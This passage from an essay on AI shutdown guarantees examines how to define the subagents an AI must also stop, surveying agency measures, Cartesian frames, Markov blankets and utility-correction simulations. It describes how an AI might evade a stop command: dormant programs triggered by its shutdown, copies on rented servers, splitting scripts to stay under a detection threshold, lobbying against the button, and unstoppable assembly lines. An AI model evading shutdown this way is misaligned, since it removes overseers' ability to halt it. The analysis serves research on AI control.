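With that specification, even Armstrong's successful robot might fail. If the paperclip were always one door to the left of the announced one, a robot with a fixed instruction to open the announced door would find nothing. It responds to new information, but always in the same way. The copy on the rented server would probably pass, although its weights are frozen too, because it could adjust if somebody told it that the supplier's button now cancels orders. Kenton and colleagues similarly count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when someone tells them about a change.

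### Agent or device

Other researchers have replaced the yes-or-no answer with a matter of degree. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that this is justified to the extent that it helps with prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a comparison of two kinds of explanation. A device description states what the system does in response to each input, and an agent description states a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

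P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions under consideration, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were rules that choose the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some wrong moves. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It counted as almost certainly a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned whenever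 it met a wall. After a hundred random moves, the probability that it was an agent was 8 per cent, since neither kind of description explained the moves well.

For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The same is true of the cement script, so the method would give it a probability near one half, which wouldn't help much in deciding whether to stop it.

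The method gives a clearer answer about systems that have learned a complicated skill. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning at go. The method therefore strongly favours calling the network an agent, even though it is a frozen policy, which generally fails the causal test. So the two tests disagree about a type of system that an AI agent could easily leave running.

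Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, and so may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, referring to a goal can't shorten the description of what it does.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but defines its measure within causal models. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

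The observer first needs to know what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues U. For each level of success at U that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence, and it means that a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes from whichever of these policies predicts the real one best:

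MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over the most-random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is whatever directly influences D, including the information available when the system makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would. The score is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

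In the hundred-doors example, let U be 1 if the robot gets the paperclip and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that always uses the announcement matches a policy that opens the announced door with probability 1. The first logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the second is ln (1/100) ≈ −4.6, so the score is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a robot that picks a door at random, the best prediction is a random guess, and the score is 0. If a faulty recorder makes the robot open the announced door half the time and one of the other 99 at random otherwise, the score is about 1.6 nats.

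MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy always gets the lowest score, 0, and that a uniquely optimal policy gets the highest, which is the sum of ln |dom(D)| over all its decisions D. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

A robot that always opens door 37, whatever it hears, gets the paperclip 1 per cent of the time. That is as often as a random robot, so it also scores 0 for the goal of getting the paperclip. But if "open door 37" is an allowed goal, it scores 4.6 nats, the same as the robot that uses the announcement. Like the broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, it fits the goal perfectly because the goal describes what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text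 it produces would not be very insightful.

They avoid the problem by measuring goals only over outcomes, not over the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. A penalty would not obviously help here, because "open door 37" is about as simple a goal as "get the paperclip". Leaving out the actions helps if the observer has picked the right outcomes. If Clippy wanted to let out whatever was behind door 37, an observer who checked only for the paperclip would give its robot a score of 0.

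The same tension appears in an experiment that MacDermott and colleagues ran on CliffWorld, a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. For the goal that the environment rewards, the optimal policy scored 37.8 nats, but a policy that made one move in ten at random scored only 2.4. When the observer searched over many possible goals, the partly random policy scored about 26. Random moves would therefore be much less effective at disguising a subagent from an observer who ran this wider search. But a search over many possible goals also gives the door-37 robot its high score.

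### Where to draw the line

A guarantee has to specify which systems will stop, so a graded measure needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues also have to make some adjustments by hand. One natural way of weighing descriptions may make everything look like an agent, so they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

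An arbitrary cutoff can still be clear, as a speed limit is, if everyone measures the same thing. But the MEG score depends heavily on how the observer sets up the problem. Suppose the observer records only whether the robot opened the announced door or some other door. There are now two options instead of a hundred, and the score of the robot that uses the announcement falls from 4.6 to ln 2, or about 0.69. The random robot's score rises from 0 to about 0.64, because it almost always opens "some other door" and so looks as if it is avoiding the paperclip. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure gives the same score for pursuing a goal and for consistently avoiding it, and that changing the sign for systems that do worse than chance would separate the two. That would fix this example, but the robot that uses the announcement would still have two very different scores, depending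 on what the observer recorded.

The score also grows with the number of decisions. Each night the cement script chooses whether to order. If the goal is to keep enough cement on site without overstocking, the script always makes the right choice and scores 0.69 nats a night. Over a week it scores about 4.9 nats, slightly more than the robot that found the paperclip.

Even if a guarantee fixed the options, outcomes, period and threshold in advance, an agent could stay under a threshold of 4 nats by writing seven scripts that each run for one night. To prevent this, an overseer would have to add up the scores of everything that works together on the agent's behalf, which raises the boundary problem again because the overseer must decide what to include.

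### Harm from things that don't adapt

A process can do lasting damage without responding to anything. The bomb in Armstrong's example needs no information about the guard, and a crane that follows a fixed program can drop a beam on someone. The cement script could empty the project's bank account if the stock sensor broke and always read zero.

Defenders of this view can say that these are ordinary hazards, for which engineers already have fuses, spending limits and emergency stops. The shutdown problem was about an agent's work continuing despite people's efforts to stop it, and a process that doesn't adapt can't continue for long against those efforts. Defenders could therefore reserve "subagent" for adaptive systems and cover everything else with a separate list of equipment and accounts.

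This is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the definition too narrow to set the scope of a guarantee by itself. Blocking a rigid process once is enough only if someone finds it before it has done its work. If the agent has scheduled a demolition for two in the morning and nobody knows about it, the program that runs the demolition never meets an obstacle, so its inability to get round one doesn't help. The heavy-machinery software in the original building-site example, which everyone wanted to stop, might be just as rigid.

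### Agents that wait

The program that Lu describes begins a task only when the agent's regular signal stops, so until then it shows no behaviour to measure. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

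One of their theorems helps detect agents that are merely patient. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state of the world, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome, so an observer can look for evidence tomorrow. But the theorem covers only decisions that already have some effect, and a program waiting for a signal looks just like one that will never do anything.

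The causal test has an advantage here because it covers what a system would do, not only what it has done. A tester could simulate the planner's shutdown and see whether the program becomes active. This works if the tester thinks of the right trigger and the program can't distinguish the simulation from a real shutdown. Armstrong raised a similar objection to his own proposal, that an agent would simply program its subagents not to look reactive.

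MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that reverse-engineering what a neural network has learned might let researchers read off its goals in a way that still holds when its situation changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a step in this direction by combining behavioural tests with probes, which are simple programs meant to extract specific information from a network's internal activity. The researchers used the probes to look for goal-relevant information both before and after the agent reasoned about its task. In the behavioural tests, the agent's performance held up when the task was transformed without being made harder, and when it required intermediate goals. But performance was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

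Difficulty matters because an agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. On four tasks that required several abilities at once, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. The distinction still matters for a shutdown guarantee because a capable system that isn't trying could start trying later.

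Probes could in principle detect a goal before a system acts on it, which would be necessary for a dormant program. To use them, the operator needs access to the network's internals and some idea of which goal to look for. The operator might have both for a copy of the planner, but probably neither for a model that belongs to another company.

### Testing before anything starts

All of these tests need either observed behaviour or experiments, but the agent or its overseer has to apply the definition before the agent creates something. Computing MEG requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, so records alone aren't enough. The causal test requires intervening on every variable and mechanism, and the system must have some way to find out about the interventions.

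The procedure can also require many experiments. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. If each had only two settings, the simplest version of the procedure could need 16 comparisons per pair, or 480 in all. With 20 two-setting variables, counting mechanisms, the worst case is about 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues say that more efficient procedures exist, though these usually trade off speed against the assumptions they need.

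Much of this is less of a problem for software. Experiments are easy to run in a simulation, and Kenton and colleagues expect that researchers will sometimes be able to identify agents from a system's design or a thought experiment. An overseer only has to read a few lines of the cement script to see that its ordering rule will never change. The overseer doesn't need to experiment on a person either, because the causal test reliably classifies humans as agents.

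It is harder to classify the systems in between, such as the other company's language model that the agent wants to put in charge of negotiations. The overseer can't read its code or change its environment to see how it responds. A cautious overseer could treat every system as adaptive until someone has shown that it isn't. The overseer can apply that rule before launch, but the guarantee would then cover the negotiating model even if the principal can't stop it.

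## Second view: a subagent is defined by how choices are divided from the environment

On this view, a system is a subagent if it takes over choices the planner would otherwise have made. The planner has let the other company's language model decide which suppliers to write to, what price to accept and when to stop negotiating. An overseer can list these choices even without being able to find out whether the model adapts. To apply the definition, someone first specifies which choices belong to the planner and which belong to its environment, then does the same for the other system. Whether the other system is a subagent depends only on how the two divisions are related.

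This view avoids much of the trouble with testing. Nobody has to provoke the system or guess its goal, and the overseer can often draw both lines before launch, because the planner has to decide what it is handing over. Rigidity no longer excludes the heavy-machinery software from the definition. Shifting the boundary between clauses is also harder, since anyone who moves it has to write down a new division and say how it relates to the old one.

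### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give a mathematical theory of such divisions. A Cartesian frame is one way of carving up the world into an agent and an environment. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states the environment could be in, and a function that takes one of each and returns the world that results:

C = (A, E, ·), where a · e is a world in W

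Within a frame, the agent is separate from its environment, as in the older theories of rational action. But we can define many frames over the same set of worlds, for example one where the agent is a whole team and one where it is a single player. The theory assumes that the agent can freely pick any option in A, and doesn't explain where that freedom comes from.

In the paper's main example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The seaside road is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun. Each entry stands for the world that results, labelled by how much she likes it.

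| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. This gives a second frame, with a third row of 6, 6, 6.

A "morphism" is a translation from one frame to another. Suppose the second frame is D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D has two halves. One half, g, turns each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent. The other half, h, runs backwards and turns each environment of D into an environment of C. The two halves must agree about what happens:

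a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every option a in A and every environment f in F

In the driver's case, the morphism from two roads to three matches each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from three roads to two, because it would have to match the country road to a road that also leads to a 6 whatever the weather, and neither of the other two does.

The theory counts two options as one if they lead to the same world in every environment. Likewise, it counts two environments as one if they lead to the same world under every option. Frames that match after duplicates are removed are "biextensionally equivalent", and for most purposes they describe the same situation. Two versions of the cement script that would always place the same orders are therefore one option for the planner, even if one is much longer than the other.

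### The subagent relation

Garrabrant and colleagues define "subagent" using a frame, written ⊥, whose agent picks the world and whose environment has only one state. A morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to choosing one of C's environments, because once the environment is fixed, each option leads to one world. C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

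In terms of tables, for every column of C, some morphism from C to D sends a column of D back to it. So whatever situation the smaller agent is in, its options can be read as options of the larger agent without changing what happens.

Equivalently, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcome is D's choice. For example, the decisions of a player and their teammates together determine what a sports team does, and the result then depends on the team's actions, the opposing side and the weather. The player's environment includes the teammates as well as the opposing side and the weather. In the paper's example of a corporation, the sales department is a subagent of the company, and a personal assistant might be a subagent of both the sales department and the company but not of the finance department.

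A subagent of a subagent is also a subagent of the original agent. So if the other company's model passes part of its work to a third model, the definition covers that model too.

### Fewer options, or a share of them

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subagent. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, and she could become one by promising herself not to take the country road. If X is a subset of Y, then up to equivalence

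C = (X, Z) and D = (Y, Z)

where the first item in each pair is the agent's options and the second is the environment's states, and any combination leads to the same world in both frames.

A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. The larger agent chooses an x and a y together, while the subagent chooses only x and finds y in its environment:

C = (X, Y × Z) and D = (X × Y, Z)

The names come from how the larger agent is rebuilt. Adding the missing options to an additive subagent restores the larger agent, while a team's options are the product of its members' options, meaning that each team option combines one option from each member.

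The paper proves that every subagent relation breaks down into these two. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent then makes part of the choice among them. For example, the planner might rule out timber and then let the negotiating model settle some of the terms for steel.

### A planner that hands over one of two choices

Suppose the planner decides whether to order cement (a) and whether to book a crane (b). Each decision is 0 for no and 1 for yes, and nothing else varies. The planner therefore has four options, and the environment has one state. The four possible worlds are w₀₀, w₀₁, w₁₀ and w₁₁, where the first digit is the value of a and the second is the value of b.

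The planner now gives the crane decision to a booking program. What remains of the planner has this frame:

| | Program doesn't book (b = 0) | Program books (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner doesn't order (a = 0) | w₀₀ | w₀₁ |
| Planner orders (a = 1) | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

The crane decision has moved from the rows to the columns. The reduced planner is a multiplicative subagent of the original one, and the morphisms translate its options into the original planner's options. If the program books the crane, "order cement" becomes "order cement and book the crane", and "don't order" becomes "don't order, but book the crane". A similar translation applies when the program doesn't book the crane.

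Swapping the rows and columns gives the program's frame. The program chooses b, and a is part of its environment, so the program is also a subagent of the original planner.

But the program is not a subagent of the planner that remains. There is no morphism between their frames, because it would have to turn a decision about the crane into a decision about cement and still produce the same world, and the four worlds all differ. The subagent relation holds between a part and the whole, not between two parts. A guarantee that covers "subagents of the planner" therefore has to describe the planner as it was before it handed anything over. If an operator defines the planner's frame as of the stop command, the booking program falls outside it.

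If the planner had simply ruled out the crane, it would have kept two options, leading to w₀₀ and w₁₀, and become an additive subagent of its earlier self. There would then be no second process to stop.

### What the relation leaves out

These definitions don't depend on whether one agent created the other. The booking program would have the same frame whether the planner wrote it, rented it or found it already running. This is partly an advantage, because the definition can cover the other company's model, which the planner didn't build. But the relation also can't distinguish a program the planner started from a colleague who has always booked the cranes.

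It doesn't say who is in charge either. Suppose the planner can order cement, not order it, or leave the matter to the script.

| | Script would order | Script wouldn't order |
|---|---|---|
| Order | cement | cement |
| Don't order | no cement | no cement |
| Leave it to the script | cement | no cement |

The planner and script together can bring about either result, and the planner is a subagent of that team. If the planner commits never to leave the result to the script, its frame loses the last row, the two columns become duplicates, and the team's frame remains. So the team is also a subagent of the planner. Garrabrant used the same structure, with a choice between cake and pie, when he first presented the theory in 2020.

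A frame also doesn't represent time explicitly. One option can be a plan for a whole year, and each entry can be a complete history. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the subagent relation can therefore describe one agent before and after a commitment, which they consider an advantage. It probably is one for studying promises, but under a shutdown guarantee the planner would acquire a new "subagent" whenever it made a commitment.

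A subagent also doesn't have to pursue anything. The basic theory includes neither probabilities nor a theory of utility, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to later work. If someone swaps the rows and columns of the driver's frame, the weather becomes an agent with three options and the driver becomes its environment, and the same mathematics applies to both frames. The theory's defenders can fairly answer that it is meant for working out what follows once someone has decided what can choose, not for finding agents.

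The relation also holds in trivial cases. Every agent is a subagent of itself and of ⊥, the imaginary agent that picks the whole world. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called "internalizing", which moves part of the environment into the agent. The original agent is always a subagent of the larger one this produces. An operator could use it to combine the planner and the weather into a team, and the weather would then be a subagent of the team.

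If the larger frame is fixed as the planner's original options, the weather doesn't count as a subagent, because the planner never controlled it. But a coin that the planner tosses to choose between two equally good suppliers still counts, as does a mail server that picks a route, because each determines something the planner could have decided itself. The relation therefore can't set a guarantee's scope by itself, because it would often make the scope far too wide.

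### Choices that disappear from the table

Whether the cement script makes a choice depends on how someone describes it. If the frame leaves open whether the script will order on a given night, the script has a share of the planner's choices. But an overseer who has read the code knows that the script orders whenever stocks are low. On that description, the planner has committed itself to this policy and the script's only option is to carry it out, so cement still arrives even though no one has a choice left.

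Choices can also disappear when the worlds are described too coarsely. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who may or may not ask for chocolate, in worlds where the alternative is an apple or an orange. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, and apples and oranges are equally enjoyable, the difference between the fruits is lost and four environments are reduced to two. Likewise, if the operator's records show only whether cement was ordered, the two columns of the planner's frame become duplicates, and the booking program seems to have nothing to decide.

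Garrabrant and colleagues offer the theory partly as a way to move between levels of description, so this is intended. But whoever writes a guarantee has to choose a level of detail at which anything that could do harm still makes a difference to the world.

### Boundaries made of information

Cartesian frames start from a division that somebody has already made. Another approach looks for the division in the statistics of the world itself, by means of a "Markov blanket". This is a set of variables B that separates an inside I from an outside O, so that the two are independent for anyone who knows B:

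P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

Suppose the planner learns about the cement in the yard only through a sensor. The planner's estimate and the real amount are strongly related. But once you know the sensor reading, knowing the real amount doesn't help you predict the estimate any better, which makes the reading a Markov blanket between them.

Markov blankets began as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later used them to mark where an organism ends, in a theory called the free energy principle. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers in this area persistently confuse a blanket in a model with a physical boundary in the world. A shutdown guarantee could easily rest on the same mistake. If an engineer's model of the planner leaves out a second network connection, the first connection may form a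 perfect blanket in the model, but cutting it would not isolate the real planner.

Like Biehl's test for patterns, a Markov blanket doesn't distinguish agents from other things. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which also has fairly clear boundaries.

Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on AI safety, has developed a looser version that he calls "boundaries". His examples include a cell membrane, a garden fence, a national border and the firewall around a local computer network. He divides the world at each moment into a system's interior V, its environment E, and a boundary with two parts. The active part A is what the interior mainly controls, such as the planner's outgoing messages. The passive part P is what the environment mainly controls, such as incoming ones. He then measures two kinds of leak:

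infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the next moment, and I(X ; Y | Z) measures how much Y helps to predict X once Z is known. Infiltration is therefore influence that gets in without passing through P, and exfiltration is influence that gets out without passing through A. Critch takes an average or a maximum of each over time, and a perfect boundary scores zero on both. He also requires the interior and boundary together to make decisions that keep the arrangement going, which seems meant to exclude things like rocks.

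These measures could help an operator who has drawn a boundary too tightly. If a program on another machine were reading the planner's memory directly, exfiltration would rise, and the operator would know that something was bypassing the official outputs. But the planner can also send a copy of itself to a rented server through its ordinary network connection. Exfiltration then stays at zero, because the influence passes through A. A boundary can therefore be perfect in Critch's sense even if everything the planner has started is outside it.

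### An agent that moves

The planner might also change machines. Suppose it runs on one server at noon and moves to a second at one o'clock if computing time there has become cheaper. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that no Markov blanket can follow an agent like this.

The argument models the world as a network of variables, each describing one place at one time. A blanket is a set of these variables. Drawing one around an agent is easy if the agent stays still or moves at a known speed in a known direction. But if the agent's path depends on what happens to it, any fixed set of variables will sometimes leave out part of the agent or include something else. A blanket around the first server at one o'clock misses the planner if it has moved, and a blanket around both servers includes whatever else is running on the one the planner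 didn't choose.

Looking to see where the planner went doesn't help, because a blanket is a fact about the model before anyone knows the values of the variables. A modeller could include a variable for "the planner at one o'clock", wherever the planner is then. But as Demski points out, a modeller who can do this has already identified the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. He said a blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside and outside independent, including one computed from many variables at once, rather than only a set of variables in the network. The temperature of a person's skin is one example, even though the skin moves. For the planner, the blanket could be "the traffic at whichever server the planner is using". Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the idea didn't explain where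 the agent is.

Demski accepted the main point and added a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate nicely to a causal model. But he thought dropping the assumption created a problem. Critch wants boundaries with causal properties, so that it makes sense to talk about inputs and outputs, and an arbitrary computed quantity may not have those properties. Demski was also unsure whether Critch's approximate boundaries count as Markov blankets.

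This is a serious problem for a shutdown guarantee, which depends on the operator being able to intervene. An operator can unplug the first server or the second, but can't unplug "whichever server the planner is using" without first finding out which one it is. Wentworth's reply saves the definition but doesn't remove that step.

### Copies and scattered parts

Copying raises a further difficulty because the planner and its copy have the same weights. Someone who doesn't know those weights can learn about one by studying the other, even if they already know all of the planner's current traffic. Strictly, then, the current traffic is not a blanket around the planner alone. This dependence doesn't help to detect the copy, because it also holds between the planner and every other customer's instance of the same model. If the modeller treats the weights as known, this dependence disappears, and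 the planner and its copy can have separate blankets.

Some defenders of Markov blankets welcome this flexibility. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that in living things the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary", and that this supports the view that minds extend into bodies and their surroundings. He may be right about minds, and a theory about minds can allow several boundaries at once. But a shutdown guarantee needs a single boundary when the command is given, because the operator has to know whether the rented server is inside it.

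An agent spread over several machines is easier to describe with a Cartesian frame, because a frame has no location. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes dividing the world into physical parts from factoring it into choices. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted to keep the word "boundary" for both. He replied that social boundaries are often hard to express in terms of particles, though he thinks they are often Markov blankets in some more abstract space.

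Suppose three servers vote each night on whether to order cement. No single server contains the decision, so a boundary around any one of them would be misleading. But together they still make one choice between two options, as a team. If one of them moves to another country, the frame stays the same. The frame won't help anyone find the server, but it does specify that the operator has to check whether anything is still making the choice about cement.

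### Listing the choices that must cease

A guarantee can therefore list choices instead of using the word "subagent". In the cement and crane example, if stopping means placing no order and making no booking, the effect of a stop command depends on who obeys it.

| Who stops | Worlds still possible |
|---|---|
| Nobody | w₀₀, w₀₁, w₁₀, w₁₁ |
| The planner only | w₀₀, w₀₁ |
| The planner and the booking program | w₀₀ |

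In the language of frames, a complete shutdown is a commitment by the whole team to a single option. An operator who halts only the planner has fixed the first digit and left the second to the program. For the building project, the list might include:

- whether to spend money from the project's account, where the fixed option is to make no new payments
- whether to accept a supplier's offer, where it is to accept none
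- where the crane moves, where it is to lower the load and then lock
- whether to start, instruct or pay anyone else to act, where it is to do none of these

The fixed option doesn't have to be inaction, so the list can allow for an orderly stop. The list should name results, such as a payment leaving the account, so that no one can exempt the cement script by arguing that its rule leaves it nothing to choose. The list also covers a choice that has been passed on several times, so the crane decision is still on it if the booking program has passed that decision to another program.

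The last entry guards against new delegation after the command, but it can't undo what the planner delegated earlier. A list of choices, like a list of processes, can also go out of date. If the planner opened a second bank account last week, a list that mentions only the project's account doesn't cover it, so the entries need to be broad.

This view also has trouble with people who are entitled to make the listed choices. Suppose that an hour after the shutdown, the human site manager orders cement from the same account to save a half-poured foundation. If the guarantee is that nobody will spend the money, the manager has broken it. If the guarantee is only that nothing will spend the money on the planner's behalf, someone has to show that the power to spend passed from the planner to the script and not to the manager. A Cartesian frame does not record how that power was passed on, and the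 script and the manager can have exactly the same row of options.

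## Third view: cover effects, whether or not an agent causes them

A shutdown guarantee could specify conditions that must hold after the stop command, regardless of who or what might prevent them. For the building project, it might promise that an hour after the command no money is leaving the project's account, the crane is empty and locked, and the rented server is idle. An operator can check each of these without deciding whether the cement script is an agent, what goal it serves or whose choices it has taken over. Similarly, if a tenancy agreement requires a flat to be empty by noon, the landlord doesn't need to find out whether a sofa left in the hall belongs to the tenant or to a friend.

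This view deals with several problems that the first two leave open. A demolition at two in the morning breaks the guarantee even if the program that runs it never adapts. Passing a task along a chain of helpers makes no difference, because a cement delivery is the same effect whether the planner or a fourth program ordered it. An agent with a reason to keep its work going also gains nothing by building something just outside the definition of "subagent", because the guarantee doesn't use the word.

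### Scoring the first action as well as the last

Soares and colleagues start with a shutdown utility that depends only on the agent's last action, a₂, which it takes after someone has pressed the button:

U_S = c_high if a₂ is a shutdown action, and c_low otherwise

An agent that turns off its own hardware therefore scores c_high even if the heavy machinery it programmed keeps running.

Soares and colleagues therefore change the function to U_S(a₁, o, a₂) when they turn to agents that can create other agents. Here a₁ is the agent's first action, o is what it observes about the button, and a₂ is its last action. If two agents both halt at the end, the programmers can now give a score of 10 to the one that first wrote stoppable software and 0 to the one that first wrote unstoppable software. The function doesn't require the first action to create an agent. Leaving a trench where it will flood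 a neighbour's cellar overnight could also lower the score.

The programmers still have to decide which first actions deserve a low score. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S gives a low score to any action that removes the agent's ability to shut down fully, but they admit in a footnote that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers have a specification of U_S at all. The score must also affect what the agent does, and under utility indifference it doesn't, because the correction cancels it.

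### An assembly line that won't stop

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* goes further towards removing agents from the description. In his model everything in the universe is a "physics process", including the agent, people, institutions, falling apples and the weather. A single function gives the probability of each possible next state of the world, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent's possible actions include commands to every machine or subagent that might ever exist, and a command to one that doesn't exist has no effect. When the agent builds a subagent, Holtman doesn't have to add a second agent to the model, because the only difference is that some commands that used to have no effect now have one.

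He ran simulations of this kind in a toy car factory. The agent can make ten cars in each time step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 and an electric car earns 1, until people decide that petrol production must end and press a button. They press it after the sixth step if the agent doesn't interfere. From then on, each petrol car earns a reward of -2. The agent can delay the press by lobbying, but it makes one fewer car in each step it spends lobbying.

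In one version, the agent can also use a step to build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. This line can be either stoppable, so that its subagent obeys a stop signal from the main agent, or unstoppable, so that it keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. Both kinds take the same effort to build. Holtman compared four agents that differ in how their rewards are corrected for the button press.

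| Agent | Line it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Lobbies for a later press |
| A correction that makes it indifferent to the press | Either | None |
| The same correction, plus a penalty if little reward would be available after a press | Stoppable | None |
| Nine-tenths of the correction | Stoppable | Some |

The agent with no correction avoids the unstoppable line because it foresees the loss that petrol cars will cause after the press. It sends the stop signal one step early, since the subagent takes a step to react. But it also lobbies against the press. The full correction removes the lobbying, but also removes the agent's reason to prefer a stoppable line. With nine-tenths of the correction, the agent takes enough account of what happens after the press to avoid the unstoppable line, but Holtman notes that it also gains a weak incentive to lobby.

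The agent with the extra penalty does better. It loses 10,000 in any state from which an agent pursuing the after-press rewards could not expect a total of at least 5. After the press, the main line can earn 10 a step from electric cars while the unstoppable line loses 20, so the total is negative and the penalty applies. The only remaining flaw in this simulation is that the agent sends the stop signal after the press, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars before it halts.

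This agent avoids the unstoppable line without any test for subagents, which is the advantage claimed for the third view. But whether the penalty applies depends on how many petrol cars the line makes. By the same arithmetic, an unstoppable line that made only two a step would cost 4, leave the factory earning 6 and never trigger the penalty.

Holtman gives a more serious example, a subagent that runs a production line for petrol engines but not whole cars. After the stop button is pressed, rewards depend only on finished cars, so none of the four agents has any reason to make that line stoppable. He considers adding a penalty for any unstoppable subagent that the agent created, but notes that somebody would then have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. For his proofs, he assumes that capable agents will usually have their own reason to keep subagents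 stoppable, since they may later need to reassign them.

### Separating obedience from shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give shutdown a variable of its own. Their shutdown problem is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, and it contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is what the AI system does before the human makes a request.
- H is the request, and H = 0 means "shut down".
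- D₂ is the system's response.
- S is 0 if the AI system "(and any subagents)" has shut down.
- U is the human's utility.

Carey and Everitt separate D₂ from S because a system may choose to obey and still fail to shut down. If it created incorrigible subagents at D₁, halting at D₂ will not make S equal 0. Conversely, a person who pulls the plug on a robot can make S equal 0 whatever the robot chooses. They call a system obedient if

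P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where do(H = 0) means that somebody sets the request to "shut down" from outside, whatever the request would otherwise have been. The test is whether everything has shut down, so good intentions at D₂ are not enough.

Suppose the planner starts the cement script on day 1, and the script will run for 30 days. On day 10 the principal gives the stop command and the planner's main process halts at once. H and D₂ are both 0, but S depends on how we read "any subagents".

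| Reading of S | S on day 10, after the main process halts | S on day 31 | Was the planner obedient on day 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the script isn't a subagent | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Wide: everything the planner started must have stopped | 1 | 0 | No, because of what it did on day 1 |

The wide reading also needs a deadline. If the operator doesn't check until day 31, the planner passes under both readings.

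How we read S also affects what an agent does on day 1. Carey and Everitt compare utility indifference with a method called causal indifference, in which the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

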